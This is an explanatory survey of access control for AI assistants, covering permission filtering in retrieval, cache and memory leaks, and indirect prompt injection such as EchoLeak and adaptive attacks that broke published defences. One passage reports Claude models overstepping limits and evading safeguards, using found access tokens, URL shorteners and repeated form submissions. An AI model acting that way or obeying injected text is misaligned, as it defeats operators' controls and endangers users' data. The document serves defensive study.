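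In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) check tool-call arguments against rules that change during the task. They argue that a policy loose enough for every task would not stop attacks, while a policy written for one task would block the others. A language model therefore writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes an update after each tool result. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked. If not, the update takes effect automatically; otherwise, it needs approval. Once a search has found Priya's suppliers, for example, Progent could limit contract lookups to those suppliers without asking her, but it would need her approval to allow access to the payroll records.

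In Shi and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on its rules being correct, though people often get them wrong, and that a hostile tool result may lead an update to relax them. The approval step prevents such an update only if the approver refuses it, and operators can remove this protection by setting Progent to approve every expansion automatically.

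MiniScope applies least privilege to OAuth scopes. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the system identifies which scopes contain others, assigns costs, and uses an optimisation program to choose among the remaining options.

### Requests with more than one reading

MiniScope needs weights for permissions because there may be no single smallest set. Priya's total could come from her 40 invoices or from a monthly summary of every department's spending. The invoices reveal more detail and the summary covers more people, but neither contains the other. Someone has to decide which disclosure is worse before an optimiser can choose between them. Benchmarks can make this choice look easier than it is. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the builders of ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose tools with more privileges than they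 need, discarded cases where the difference in privilege was ambiguous.

The wording of a request can be ambiguous too. "My contractors" might mean the people whose invoices Priya approves or everyone who works on her projects. With the narrower meaning, the tool layer may leave out invoices she wanted, and with the broader one it may read documents she did not need. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt could lead the system to derive a broader task than the user intended. They want evaluations to report false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

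The tool layer can ask the user, but each question takes their attention. When PRISM cannot determine which of two roles applies, it grants only the tools both roles share and asks the user to confirm the rest, which happened in 6.8% of sessions. Progent's 6% is a share of updates, so one long task could produce several requests. Li and colleagues warn that people accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

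*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reduces the number of questions the system asks the user by recording which permissions depend on which parts of a request. Suppose a user books flights for two passengers with a limit of $100 each, and changing one passenger's date raises that fare to $120. The system asks the user to raise that passenger's limit and leaves the other booking's approval in place. If Priya extended her question to two quarters, a similar system would update the period and keep the rest. Wang and colleagues found that the method made actions safer in simulated airline and retail tasks with three models. Developers must write the rules for each kind of task in advance, which is practical for refunds but difficult for open-ended questions about a document collection.

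### Why the limit must sit outside the model

Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot enforce a policy, although they accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised calls. Telling the model to search only last quarter's invoices would be much simpler, but a model follows instructions with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. Agents also use excessive permissions when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less powerful one would have been enough.

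In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on Claude models that had acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to identify where a photo was taken. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains that the model could not click through a local government's property map as a person would, so it found access tokens and queried the map's server directly. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude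 AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

Limits can fail whether they exist only as instructions or are built into tools. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic had built limits on URL length into some of its fetch tools to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, but several models got around them with free URL shorteners.

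The length limit was enforced outside the model and still failed, because a short address can redirect to a long one. A limit has to apply to what the operator wants to control, which here means checking the final address and every redirect before it. Similarly, limiting Priya's search to 20 results per call does little to limit how much the assistant reads if it can make 100 calls.

Engadget reports that Anthropic responded by heavily restricting what models can do with the fetch tool. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the company is also removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, and it acknowledged that alignment training alone may not be enough. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in tests, but this is weak evidence that they would stop new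 workarounds.

Surapani and colleagues observe that placing a check closer to the documents than to the model makes it harder to bypass but gives it less information about the task, and possibly none. Priya's employer can put checks in both places. The tool layer can compare the source and the quarter with her request, and the finance server can separately enforce her permissions on every document.

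### When permitted searches add up

Even perfect checks on every call do not solve the aggregation problem. Suppose Sam, another employee, may see cost totals but not individual invoices. Sam asks for the total cost of all of Priya's contractors, which is $400,000, and then for the total without Tom, which is $370,000. Both answers are permitted, but together they reveal that Tom received $30,000.

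Database researchers have long known about this kind of inference. Their defences include auditing query histories and adding random noise to answers, but Surapani and colleagues argue that these do not transfer directly to agents, which combine many kinds of source by reasoning in ordinary language. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of them records. A strict ban on combining sources would remove much of the assistant's value.

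The problem grows when a company runs several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing, at the design stage, how different agents' permissions could combine. This analysis can identify arrangements that need a redesign or an approval step, but it does not replace checks while the agents run.

Surapani and colleagues list several possible limits, including query budgets, restrictions on the purpose of a search, and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but they consider none of them a settled answer. A query budget strict enough to stop Sam would also stop Priya, because Sam needed only two questions to work out Tom's pay, while Priya's legitimate question may take five searches. To distinguish the two, the tool layer would have to assess what a set of results reveals in combination. ToolFence and Progent check calls against rules, and PRISM selects tools, so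 none of them does this.

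## Filtering documents by permission during search

A search ranks chunks by how well they match a question, and the score contains no information about who may read them. Another manager's invoice can match Priya's question about contractor costs as closely as her own invoices do. Permission therefore has to be a separate condition. Arceo and Narsing define the chunks that a secure search may return as

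{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ ∧ permit(u, d)}

Here d is a chunk in the collection D, q is the query, u is the user, and θ is the lowest relevance score worth returning. The formula does not specify which condition to apply first, but the order affects how many permitted chunks a search finds, how long it takes, and whether the results reveal anything about documents the user cannot access.

### Before, after, or in separate indexes

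Many systems store the chunks' number lists, called vectors, in a graph that links each chunk to similar ones. A search follows the links towards closer matches and keeps the best candidates in a queue. This is fast because it examines only a small part of the collection, but it can miss good matches. There are three main ways to add permissions:

| Design | What happens when Priya searches | Main weakness |
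|---|---|---|
| Post-filtering | The index finds the best matches among all 10,000 chunks, then software removes those she may not read | Too few results remain |
| Pre-filtering | The index restricts the search to her 2,000 chunks before or while it ranks them | Graph searches can become slow or incomplete |
| Separate indexes | The system searches an index that holds only chunks her role may read | Shared documents need several copies |

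Post-filtering is the easiest method to add because it doesn't change the index. Suppose Priya is allowed to read 20% of the chunks. If permission is independent of relevance, a top-10 search leaves her with an average of two chunks, and about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) it leaves her with none. If the two chunks were invoices of average size, they would give a total of $20,000 instead of $400,000.

The real odds may be worse, because her question matches all 260 contractor invoices in the company and only 40 are hers. If the top ten were drawn at random from those 260, about 1.5 would pass the filter on average, and the chance that none would pass would rise to about 18%.

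When filtering leaves too few results, the usual remedy is over-fetching, or retrieving more candidates than the answer needs. *SIEVE* (2025) describes a common rule: divide the number of results wanted by the share of items that qualify, and double the search if too few remain. If a user may read 20% of the collection and the answer needs ten results, the first search fetches 50 candidates. On average ten of these are permitted, but about 44% of the time there are fewer. Doubling to 100 candidates cuts that risk to about 0.2%. For a user who may read only 0.1% of the collection, the first search would need 10,000 candidates.

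The simplest form of pre-filtering selects the permitted chunks and compares the question with each one. This misses nothing, and it is quick for Priya's 2,000 chunks. It can be slow in a very large collection, so some systems choose a method for each query. *FAVOR* (2026) uses this full comparison when fewer than about 1% of items qualify and searches the graph otherwise.

Filtering inside the graph is harder, because a search that visits only permitted chunks can run out of links to follow. *RACORN* (2026) measured this for an existing method, ACORN-1, on collections of 1 million to 100 million vectors. When 1% of items qualified, between 2.4% and 10.5% of queries returned fewer results than requested. When 0.1% qualified, every query fell short, and the method found almost none of the correct matches. A standard graph search that also passed through items that didn't qualify still found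 the correct matches, but its response time grew to hundreds of milliseconds.

Filter-aware search can still be much faster than post-filtering. In one comparison in *NaviX* (2025), a post-filtering system's response time rose from about 10 to 334 milliseconds as fewer items passed the filter, while NaviX's rose from about 8 to 53.

A product's filtering method is not always obvious. Arceo and Narsing list pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, among the systems that can filter during the search. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) instead gives it as an example of post-filtering, which can return too few results with a graph index. Operators should therefore test their own configuration with users who can read very few documents.

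Separate indexes avoid the filtering problem but take more storage. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, describe the extra work in a shared index with an inflation factor:

λ = ⌈chunks in the index ÷ chunks in the index that the role may read⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For Priya, λ is 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5, so the queue of candidates has to be five times as long. A separate index for each role avoids the longer queue, but it increases storage by half in a small example with three roles. Storage grows further when users have several roles, since each combination could need its own index.

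Han and colleagues propose a compromise that groups chunks the same roles may read, then copies or merges groups within a storage budget. Their system searches the fully permitted groups first, and extends its search of a partly permitted group only if that group might contain a better match. In tests with single-role queries, the version that was faster to build ran 2.2 to 4.2 times as fast as SIEVE. They also found that one shared index with post-filtering is more efficient for users who may read a large part of the collection. Priya's company has only 10,000 chunks, so it could use the exact comparison and avoid this complexity.

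### Testing the permission check

Arceo and Narsing tested permission checks on three invented tenants, which are groups that share a system but not their documents. The finance, engineering and legal tenants had 100 documents each. They compared searches with and without a permission check, which they call gating, and ran the agent's loop on either the client or the server. In each of the four configurations, they sent 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user's search for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one forbidden chunk.

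Without gating, 98% to 100% of the probes leaked, compared with none when gating was used. The ungated rate was so high partly because every probe asked for another tenant's material. In a separate benchmark, with artificial vectors that made the tenants' documents look very similar, ungated search leaked on 52% of queries.

Zero leaks in 300 probes puts the true leak rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for probes like these. If each probe had an independent 1% chance of leaking, all 300 would pass about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A better reason to expect no leaks is that ordinary code compares the user's attributes with each document's label in the same way every time. This reasoning assumes that the login system identifies the tenant correctly, the labels are right, and the index applies its filters correctly, none of which the experiment tested.

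The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authorisation server took about 14 of these, finding the tenant's documents took about five, and evaluating the policy took less than one. Since the hosted model took three to seven seconds to respond, users would not notice the delay.

Incomplete results were a much larger cost. The index in these tests, sqlite-vec, could not filter during the search, so the software fetched five times as many candidates as it needed and filtered them afterwards. Arceo and Narsing measured Recall@5, the share of the relevant chunks that appear in the top five results:

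| Chunks in the collection | Recall@5 with post-filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

The number of candidates stayed the same while more documents from other tenants competed for those places. At 50,000 chunks the search leaked nothing but missed almost all the relevant results. Arceo and Narsing recommend indexes that filter during the search, and report that these keep Recall@5 at 1.000 for every size in the table.

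The tests also included 90 prompts that tried to persuade the system to release another tenant's documents, for example by overriding its instructions or impersonating another role. Without gating, 80% of these prompts retrieved forbidden chunks when the loop ran on the client, and 62% did when it ran on the server. With gating, none did, because the permission check does not take the prompt's wording into account.

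Gating protects only documents that the user cannot read. If Priya may read support tickets, the outsider's ticket passes the check, and its text could lead the assistant to misuse any of her 2,000 chunks. The 90 probes do not measure this risk because their hostile text was in the user's request, not in a retrieved document.

### Where the check runs

An application can filter search results itself, but then every search feature has to apply the filter correctly. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems. It cites a finding that retrieving first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries, and concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones.

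Row-level security moves the permission rule into the database. An administrator attaches a policy to a table, and the database applies it to every query an ordinary user makes. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared filtering in the database with filtering in application code, on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. In 1,000 simulated queries, the application filter leaked 0.2% of the time and the database filter never did.

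Budigi and Sirigiri simulated the bugs that caused the 0.2%, so it is not an estimate of how often real systems leak. Their sample database query also has the permission conditions written into its text, so a developer could still leave them out. A policy attached to the table would prevent that mistake.

Keeping everything in one database also made some searches faster. Adding a date filter raised the split system's median response time to 9.63 milliseconds, compared with 0.75 milliseconds for the single database. Budigi and Sirigiri accept that specialised vector databases remain better for unfiltered searches of very large collections.

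### Traces of hidden documents

Post-filtering can reveal something about hidden documents even when it removes them all from the results. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) describes post-filtering as P(Q(D)), where the system runs the query Q on all the data D and then applies the policy P. The alternative, Q(P(D)), applies the policy first. Both should return the same records, but with post-filtering the amount of work and the relevance scores can depend on records the user cannot read.

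One trace is response time. PostgreSQL can apply simple conditions, such as whether two values are equal, before a row-level policy, because this lets it use its indexes. It then checks the policy on each matching row:

total time ≈ time to run the query + time to check the policy on the matches

A query that matches only hidden rows therefore takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, although both return an empty list.

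Relevance scores can also leak information about hidden documents. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used text search engines, give more weight to rare words. They measure rarity by counting the documents that contain each word, including documents the user cannot read. If a word is common in hidden documents, a visible document that contains it gets a lower score. The basic similarity score in vector search does not have this problem because it depends only on the question and one chunk, but many systems combine vector search with keyword search, which can still leak information.

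Earlier researchers had used such traces to test whether a particular value was present in hidden data. Espiritu and Cash showed that an ordinary user who can send flexible queries can recover whole records from PostgreSQL and approximate text from the two search engines. This is a much more serious leak, though they worked under favourable conditions and did not attack live systems. An assistant that accepts only search words and a few fixed filters limits the queries an attacker can send, but Espiritu and Cash did not establish how much an attacker could still recover.

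Their fix for PostgreSQL has two parts. The administrator sorts each index first by the field that determines access, such as the clinic in a hospital database, and then rewrites the policy so that the database can use that order. The search then stays within the user's own part of the index. With both changes, the timing test was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. With only one, it remained 100% accurate. The fix does not work for policies that depend on complicated rules for each row, and it slows searches by staff who may read everything.

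For text search, an engine can calculate word statistics from documents the user may read, or from a public collection. It must also limit autocomplete to words in visible documents. Physically separate indexes close these channels completely, but the operator must then maintain many indexes. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing and cache side channels from their guarantee, so their result of zero leaks does not cover any of these channels.

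### Copying permissions into an index

Company documents often come from a system with its own access lists, such as Microsoft's SharePoint. A vector does not carry those lists with it. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how engineers copied them into a search index:

1. An ingestion program reads each document and its permissions. It can open only the sites that administrators have approved for it.
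2. The program works out which permissions the document inherits from its folder or site, to produce one explicit list of users and groups.
3. It records people and groups by permanent identifiers, because names and email addresses change.
4. It stores the list with every chunk of the document.
5. When someone searches, a filter admits only chunks whose list includes that person or one of their groups.

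The copy can become out of date. If the program runs at 2 a.m. every day and Priya loses access to a folder at 9 a.m., she can still find its contents for 17 hours. New permissions are also delayed, so she may miss documents she is now allowed to read. Microsoft suggests updating the index when permissions change and refreshing it more often for sensitive material. The customer in this project accepted a limited delay.

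Microsoft offers an option to search SharePoint directly instead of a copied index. This follows SharePoint's own access rules, but each search then depends on SharePoint being available. An operator could also search the copied index and check only the final ten chunks against SharePoint. This would catch recent revocations with little extra work, but it would miss documents the user has only recently gained access to, because the old permissions would already have excluded them.

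According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the service returns an error if it cannot evaluate the access lists, and never returns partly filtered results. If an application does not send the user's token, the service returns only public documents. In two earlier preview versions, an application that had valid credentials of its own but sent no user token received every document. Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

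Some permissions are lost in copying. The service supports up to 1,000 permission entries for each SharePoint file but only 32 for each file in Azure Data Lake Storage, and it may not enforce entries beyond the limit. Microsoft also said that an earlier preview did not support SharePoint's own groups, which the May 2026 preview supports. An operator should check for such gaps before relying on the filter.

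Labels can also be wrong from the start. If 1% of the 8,000 chunks that Priya may not read were wrongly labelled as open to her, the filter would let 80 forbidden chunks through to her even when working correctly. Liu and colleagues cite research in which some retrieval defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were randomly corrupted.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests testing an index that covers many code repositories by running the same query from accounts with different access. If the query matches restricted material and every account gets the same results, the index is bypassing the permission system. The book also recommends regularly comparing the index with its sources, which can catch errors that a single test would miss.

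### Caches and conversation memory

A search that filters documents correctly can still leak information if the system reuses its results for someone else. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes three layers of cache: one for the model's intermediate calculations, one for the retrieved documents, and one for the finished answer. Suppose the finance director asks about contractor costs and receives the company-wide total of $2.6 million. If Priya then asks a similar question and the system reuses that answer, she learns a figure that her own search could not have produced.

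The paper proposes four tests before reusing an answer. The questions must be similar, the retrieved chunks must largely overlap, shared chunks must be the same version, and the new chunks must support the old answer. These tests would probably stop this leak, since Priya's 40 invoices overlap little with the director's 260. However, none checks the reader's identity. Two colleagues may share nine of ten chunks while the cached answer draws partly on the tenth, in which case only the last test could block its reuse.

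Keeping separate cache entries for users with different permissions is safer. *Local-Splitter* (2026), a system for coding agents, separates its cache by workspace and deletes entries after a set time. This separation is a security boundary only if everyone in the workspace may read the same material. The cache also needs to account for revoked permissions. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) proposes recording a permission's version and checking it at the time of use, with a separate check for whether the underlying resource has changed. Both measures reduce the time and money that a cache saves.

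Caches of the model's intermediate calculations are harder to separate, because systems often share them among all tenants to save memory. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) identifies this sharing as a possible side channel. The cache may reveal something about another tenant's activity even if it never returns that tenant's text.

Conversation memory creates a similar problem over a longer period. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory assistant that learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in shared notes. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the assistant may summarise those notes and reveal unpublished research. Filtering the original documents would not help, because the notes do not carry their access lists.

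*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes labelling each memory with the people who were present when the agent learned it. The label also has to apply to summaries and other facts derived from the memory, and the system checks it before the model receives anything. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) argues that checking the answer would be too late, because the model would already have read the forbidden fact. A test that looks only at answers could also miss the exposure, because the model might still give an acceptable answer.

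Permissions can also change during a conversation. If Priya loses access to the finance files at noon, the invoices she retrieved in the morning may still be in the assistant's context. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking authorisation on every turn, and these checks should include the older material. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that removing a document from an index also leaves its influence in cached prompts and summaries.

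Current memory systems do not handle these problems reliably. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memory for usefulness, access control and deletion, and concluded that current agents are far from ready for shared institutional use. A low leak rate can also be misleading. In *MemArena* (2026), systems withheld protected facts mainly because they had failed to find them. One keyword search method left the relevant conversation out of its top ten results for 76.7% of the forbidden questions. Better search could therefore make such a system leak more.

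### Asking a model to judge access

The checks described so far compare identifiers with lists. Some researchers instead use a language model to judge whether a person should receive certain information. Access lists apply to whole documents, but a model could withhold only the confidential passages in a document and release the rest. It could also apply a policy written in ordinary language, without anyone having to label each file.

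In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a model checks the user's question before the search and the answer afterwards. They tested it on the rules of the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each type of character may use only certain spells. The correct decision was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and allow the other 128. With the best of four models, the system decided correctly 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a simple filter that matched the character type with the spell's labels.

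The two systems differed mainly in what they let through. Their published precision and recall imply the following approximate numbers:

| System | Forbidden questions let through (of 261) | Legitimate questions blocked (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 23 | 35 |
| Simple filter | 5 | 32 |

The comparison probably understates the advantage of the simple filter. Some of its failures happened because the model that wrote the answers had already learned the spells during training, which is much less likely with a company's private invoices. Others happened because the search missed the right document. The filter did not misread a permission in either case.

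ARBITER's 9% leak rate is too high for confidential documents, especially since a user who is refused can rephrase the question and try again. Lorenzo and colleagues say the approach may not suit systems where access control must be absolute. They did not measure the delay from the extra model calls.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), one small model was 88.5% accurate when it only classified requests and 74.5% when it either answered or refused. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found that models still granted some forbidden requests and refused some legitimate ones. Newer and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but their decisions would still depend on how a user phrases the question.

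A model can be useful as a second check, particularly for confidential passages in documents that a user may otherwise read. The system would return a chunk only if both checks passed:

allowed = permit(u, d) ∧ model approves

With this arrangement, the model could mistakenly hide one of Priya's own invoices, but it could not show her any of the 8,000 chunks that the permission check excludes.

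## How retrieved text comes to act as an instruction

Priya is allowed to read her company's support tickets, so a ticket from an outsider passes every permission check. The ticket can still do harm, because the model may carry out a request in it as if Priya had made it. In an indirect prompt injection like this one, an attacker places text in material that a model will later read, and the model follows the text as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model.

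### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Priya's question, the sequence contains the operator's instructions, the tool definitions, her question, and the chunks that the search returned. Applications put markers between these parts, but the markers are also tokens. Training teaches the model to give the operator's text more weight than a retrieved chunk, and it usually does, but no mechanism forces it to.

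Other software can reliably separate data from instructions. When a customer types a name into a web form, a well-written program passes it to the database as a value, which the database never runs as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that this kind of checking does not work reliably for prompts, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check. A request to send last quarter's invoices to a certain address has the same form whether an employee's director or a stranger wrote it.

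Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to the ability that makes these models useful, which is that people can give them a new task in plain words. Developers also include text in a model's input because they want it to influence the output. If an invoice states that its amount excludes tax, the answer should reflect that, so a system cannot simply stop retrieved text from having any effect. Tool descriptions are also part of the input, and according to *SPA* (2026), a malicious description can sway the model's choice of tools before any search has run.

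### From the ticket to the answer

Suppose Priya's assistant follows its invoice search with a search for disputed bills, which covers support tickets. The attack then takes five steps:

1. The outsider submits the ticket through the company's public support form. Most of it reads like an ordinary complaint about a contractor's bill, but part of it asks the assistant to do something else.
2. The ingestion program adds the ticket's chunks to the search index, with Priya on their access list.
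3. The assistant's search returns one of these chunks, because it closely matches a query about disputed bills.
4. The application adds the chunk to the conversation, next to the invoices.
5. The model either ignores the request or follows it, by changing its answer or generating a tool call that Priya never wanted.

The tool layer receives an unwanted call in the same form as any other and runs it with Priya's permissions. The assistant has become a confused deputy for an attacker who could not log in. The attacker does not need to know that Priya exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises those inboxes.

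The result can be a false answer, a leak or an unauthorised action, and each calls for different protection.

Retrieved text can cause a false answer without any tool call beyond the search. If the ticket causes the model to leave out Tom's invoices, Priya reads that her contractors cost $370,000 instead of $400,000. Removing the assistant's other tools would not prevent this.

Microsoft lists several ways that researchers have shown data can leak out of a system. The model can write an image link whose address contains private data, and the user's browser sends the data to the attacker when it loads the image. An ordinary link does the same if the user clicks it. A tool that can post to a public site can leak data more directly. An attacker who can observe a tool's effects can also learn one bit of information from whether the tool ran.

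An assistant's tools limit which unauthorised actions it can take. One that can only search cannot approve a payment, but one that can send email could send fraudulent links to Priya's colleagues. Those messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would come from her account.

### Why a login does not make a document safe: EchoLeak

A login controls who can read a company's document collection, but outsiders write much of what is in it. Customers open tickets, suppliers send invoices and job applicants submit CVs. Employees also paste text from websites into their own documents. An assistant that obeyed any document behind the login would therefore follow instructions written by outsiders.

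Researchers have known about the general problem since at least 2023, when Greshake and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*. Reddy and Gujral credit them with demonstrating that hidden text on a web page could lead a chatbot to override its rules. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case in a workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider's email could make the assistant search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, but the attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024.

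EchoLeak, a later flaw in the same product, could be exploited without the user clicking anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is a first-hand account from Aim Labs, the research group that found it. Only employees could use Copilot, but Copilot searched their mailboxes, and anyone could send them email. The attacker's email covered many subjects so that it would match many questions. When an employee asked about one of those subjects, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions, and put sensitive information from the conversation into the address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

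Several safeguards failed. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because the instructions in it seemed to address the human recipient. The filter that removed outside links did not recognise every link format. The browser was supposed to load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from elsewhere. Copilot had legitimate access to everything it leaked because it worked with the employee's permissions.

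Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May. The public record, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as 9.3, or critical. EchoLeak is evidence that injection can work against a widely used product, though an assessment by the US agency CISA, included in the record at GCVE (2025), found no exploitation. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack.

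Ravia describes what amounts to a confused deputy and argues that text from outside the organisation should not be able to direct the model to internal data without the user's explicit consent. This restriction would have stopped EchoLeak whether or not a detector recognised the email as malicious.

### Injected text on the public web

Attackers write such text outside laboratories, though most of the examples researchers have found are crude. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Software first looked for typical phrases, then Google's Gemini model judged the intent of each match, and finally people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because security articles and research papers quote injected instructions to explain them.

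In the real attempts, some site owners played pranks, such as telling AI systems to change their tone. Others added guidance for summaries, tried to keep AI agents away, or asked assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Only a few tried to steal data, and a few included commands to delete the reader's files, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Requests for recommendations matter most for a search assistant because they aim to make it give false answers, which requires no access to tools.

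Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not state how many pages this represents, so it is unclear how common they are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples in the same week. Google's archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how often text is planted in support tickets or email.

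### Marking, priority and detection

Developers have three main ways to make a model less likely to follow retrieved text. They can mark the text, train the model to rank its sources of instructions, or use a separate detector.

Spotlighting, Microsoft's method for marking retrieved text, has three versions. The application can put randomly chosen symbols before and after the text, insert a special character throughout it, or convert it into an encoding such as base64, which the model can read but which looks nothing like an ordinary request. In each version, the operator instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Marking requires no new training, so Priya's employer could add it to the tool layer. But the model still has to follow the operator's instruction, and some versions make its main task harder.

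Developers can train a model to put the operator's instructions first and the user's second, and not to treat text from a tool as an instruction. They train it on conflicts between these sources and reward it for respecting the order. Priya's assistant should then treat the ticket as evidence about a dispute, even if the ticket contains an urgent request. This protection is part of the model, so the operator does not have to build it but cannot easily inspect it.

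A detector is usually a smaller model that classifies text as safe or suspicious before the main model reads it. It can also alert security staff. Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, sends its alerts to the company's threat-monitoring service, where staff can connect them with others. As Google found in its web survey, attacks can be hard to identify because a harmless security guide may contain the same phrases. If a detector wrongly removes one of Priya's invoices, her total will be $10,000 too low, so the tool layer should report that it withheld a document.

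Microsoft calls all these defences probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that it fails. It distinguishes them from deterministic defences, such as blocking a known route for leaks, which work regardless of what the model does.

### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark of simulated tasks on which Li and colleagues tested ToolFence. The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Each test combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send calendar entries to an outsider.

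The benchmark places the hostile text where an attacker could realistically write it, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated system to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as a transfer of money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids relying on another model's judgement. Researchers report the attack success rate together with the share of ordinary tasks completed, because an agent could resist all attacks by refusing every request.

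Checks of this kind are good at detecting a payment or an email but less good at detecting false answers, which may change nothing in the simulated system. The tasks also make the right response to retrieved instructions fairly simple, since a model could do well by ignoring all of them. Such a model could still be a poor assistant, because real documents often contain instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as the payment reference on a bill. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful instructions from third parties and tasks whose plans change along the way.

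AgentDojo's original attacks are now too weak to test some models. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 of its injected instructions against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, with no added defence, and only 0.2% succeeded. AgentDojo's creators had described their attacks as relatively simple and expected others to add stronger ones.

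### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can study a defence and try again, which a test using a fixed set of attacks does not capture. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapted to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated methods generated candidate attacks, scored each one against the defence, and used the results to write better candidates. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

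Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. These are the results for several defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Over 95% |
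| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its tool calls | 95% |

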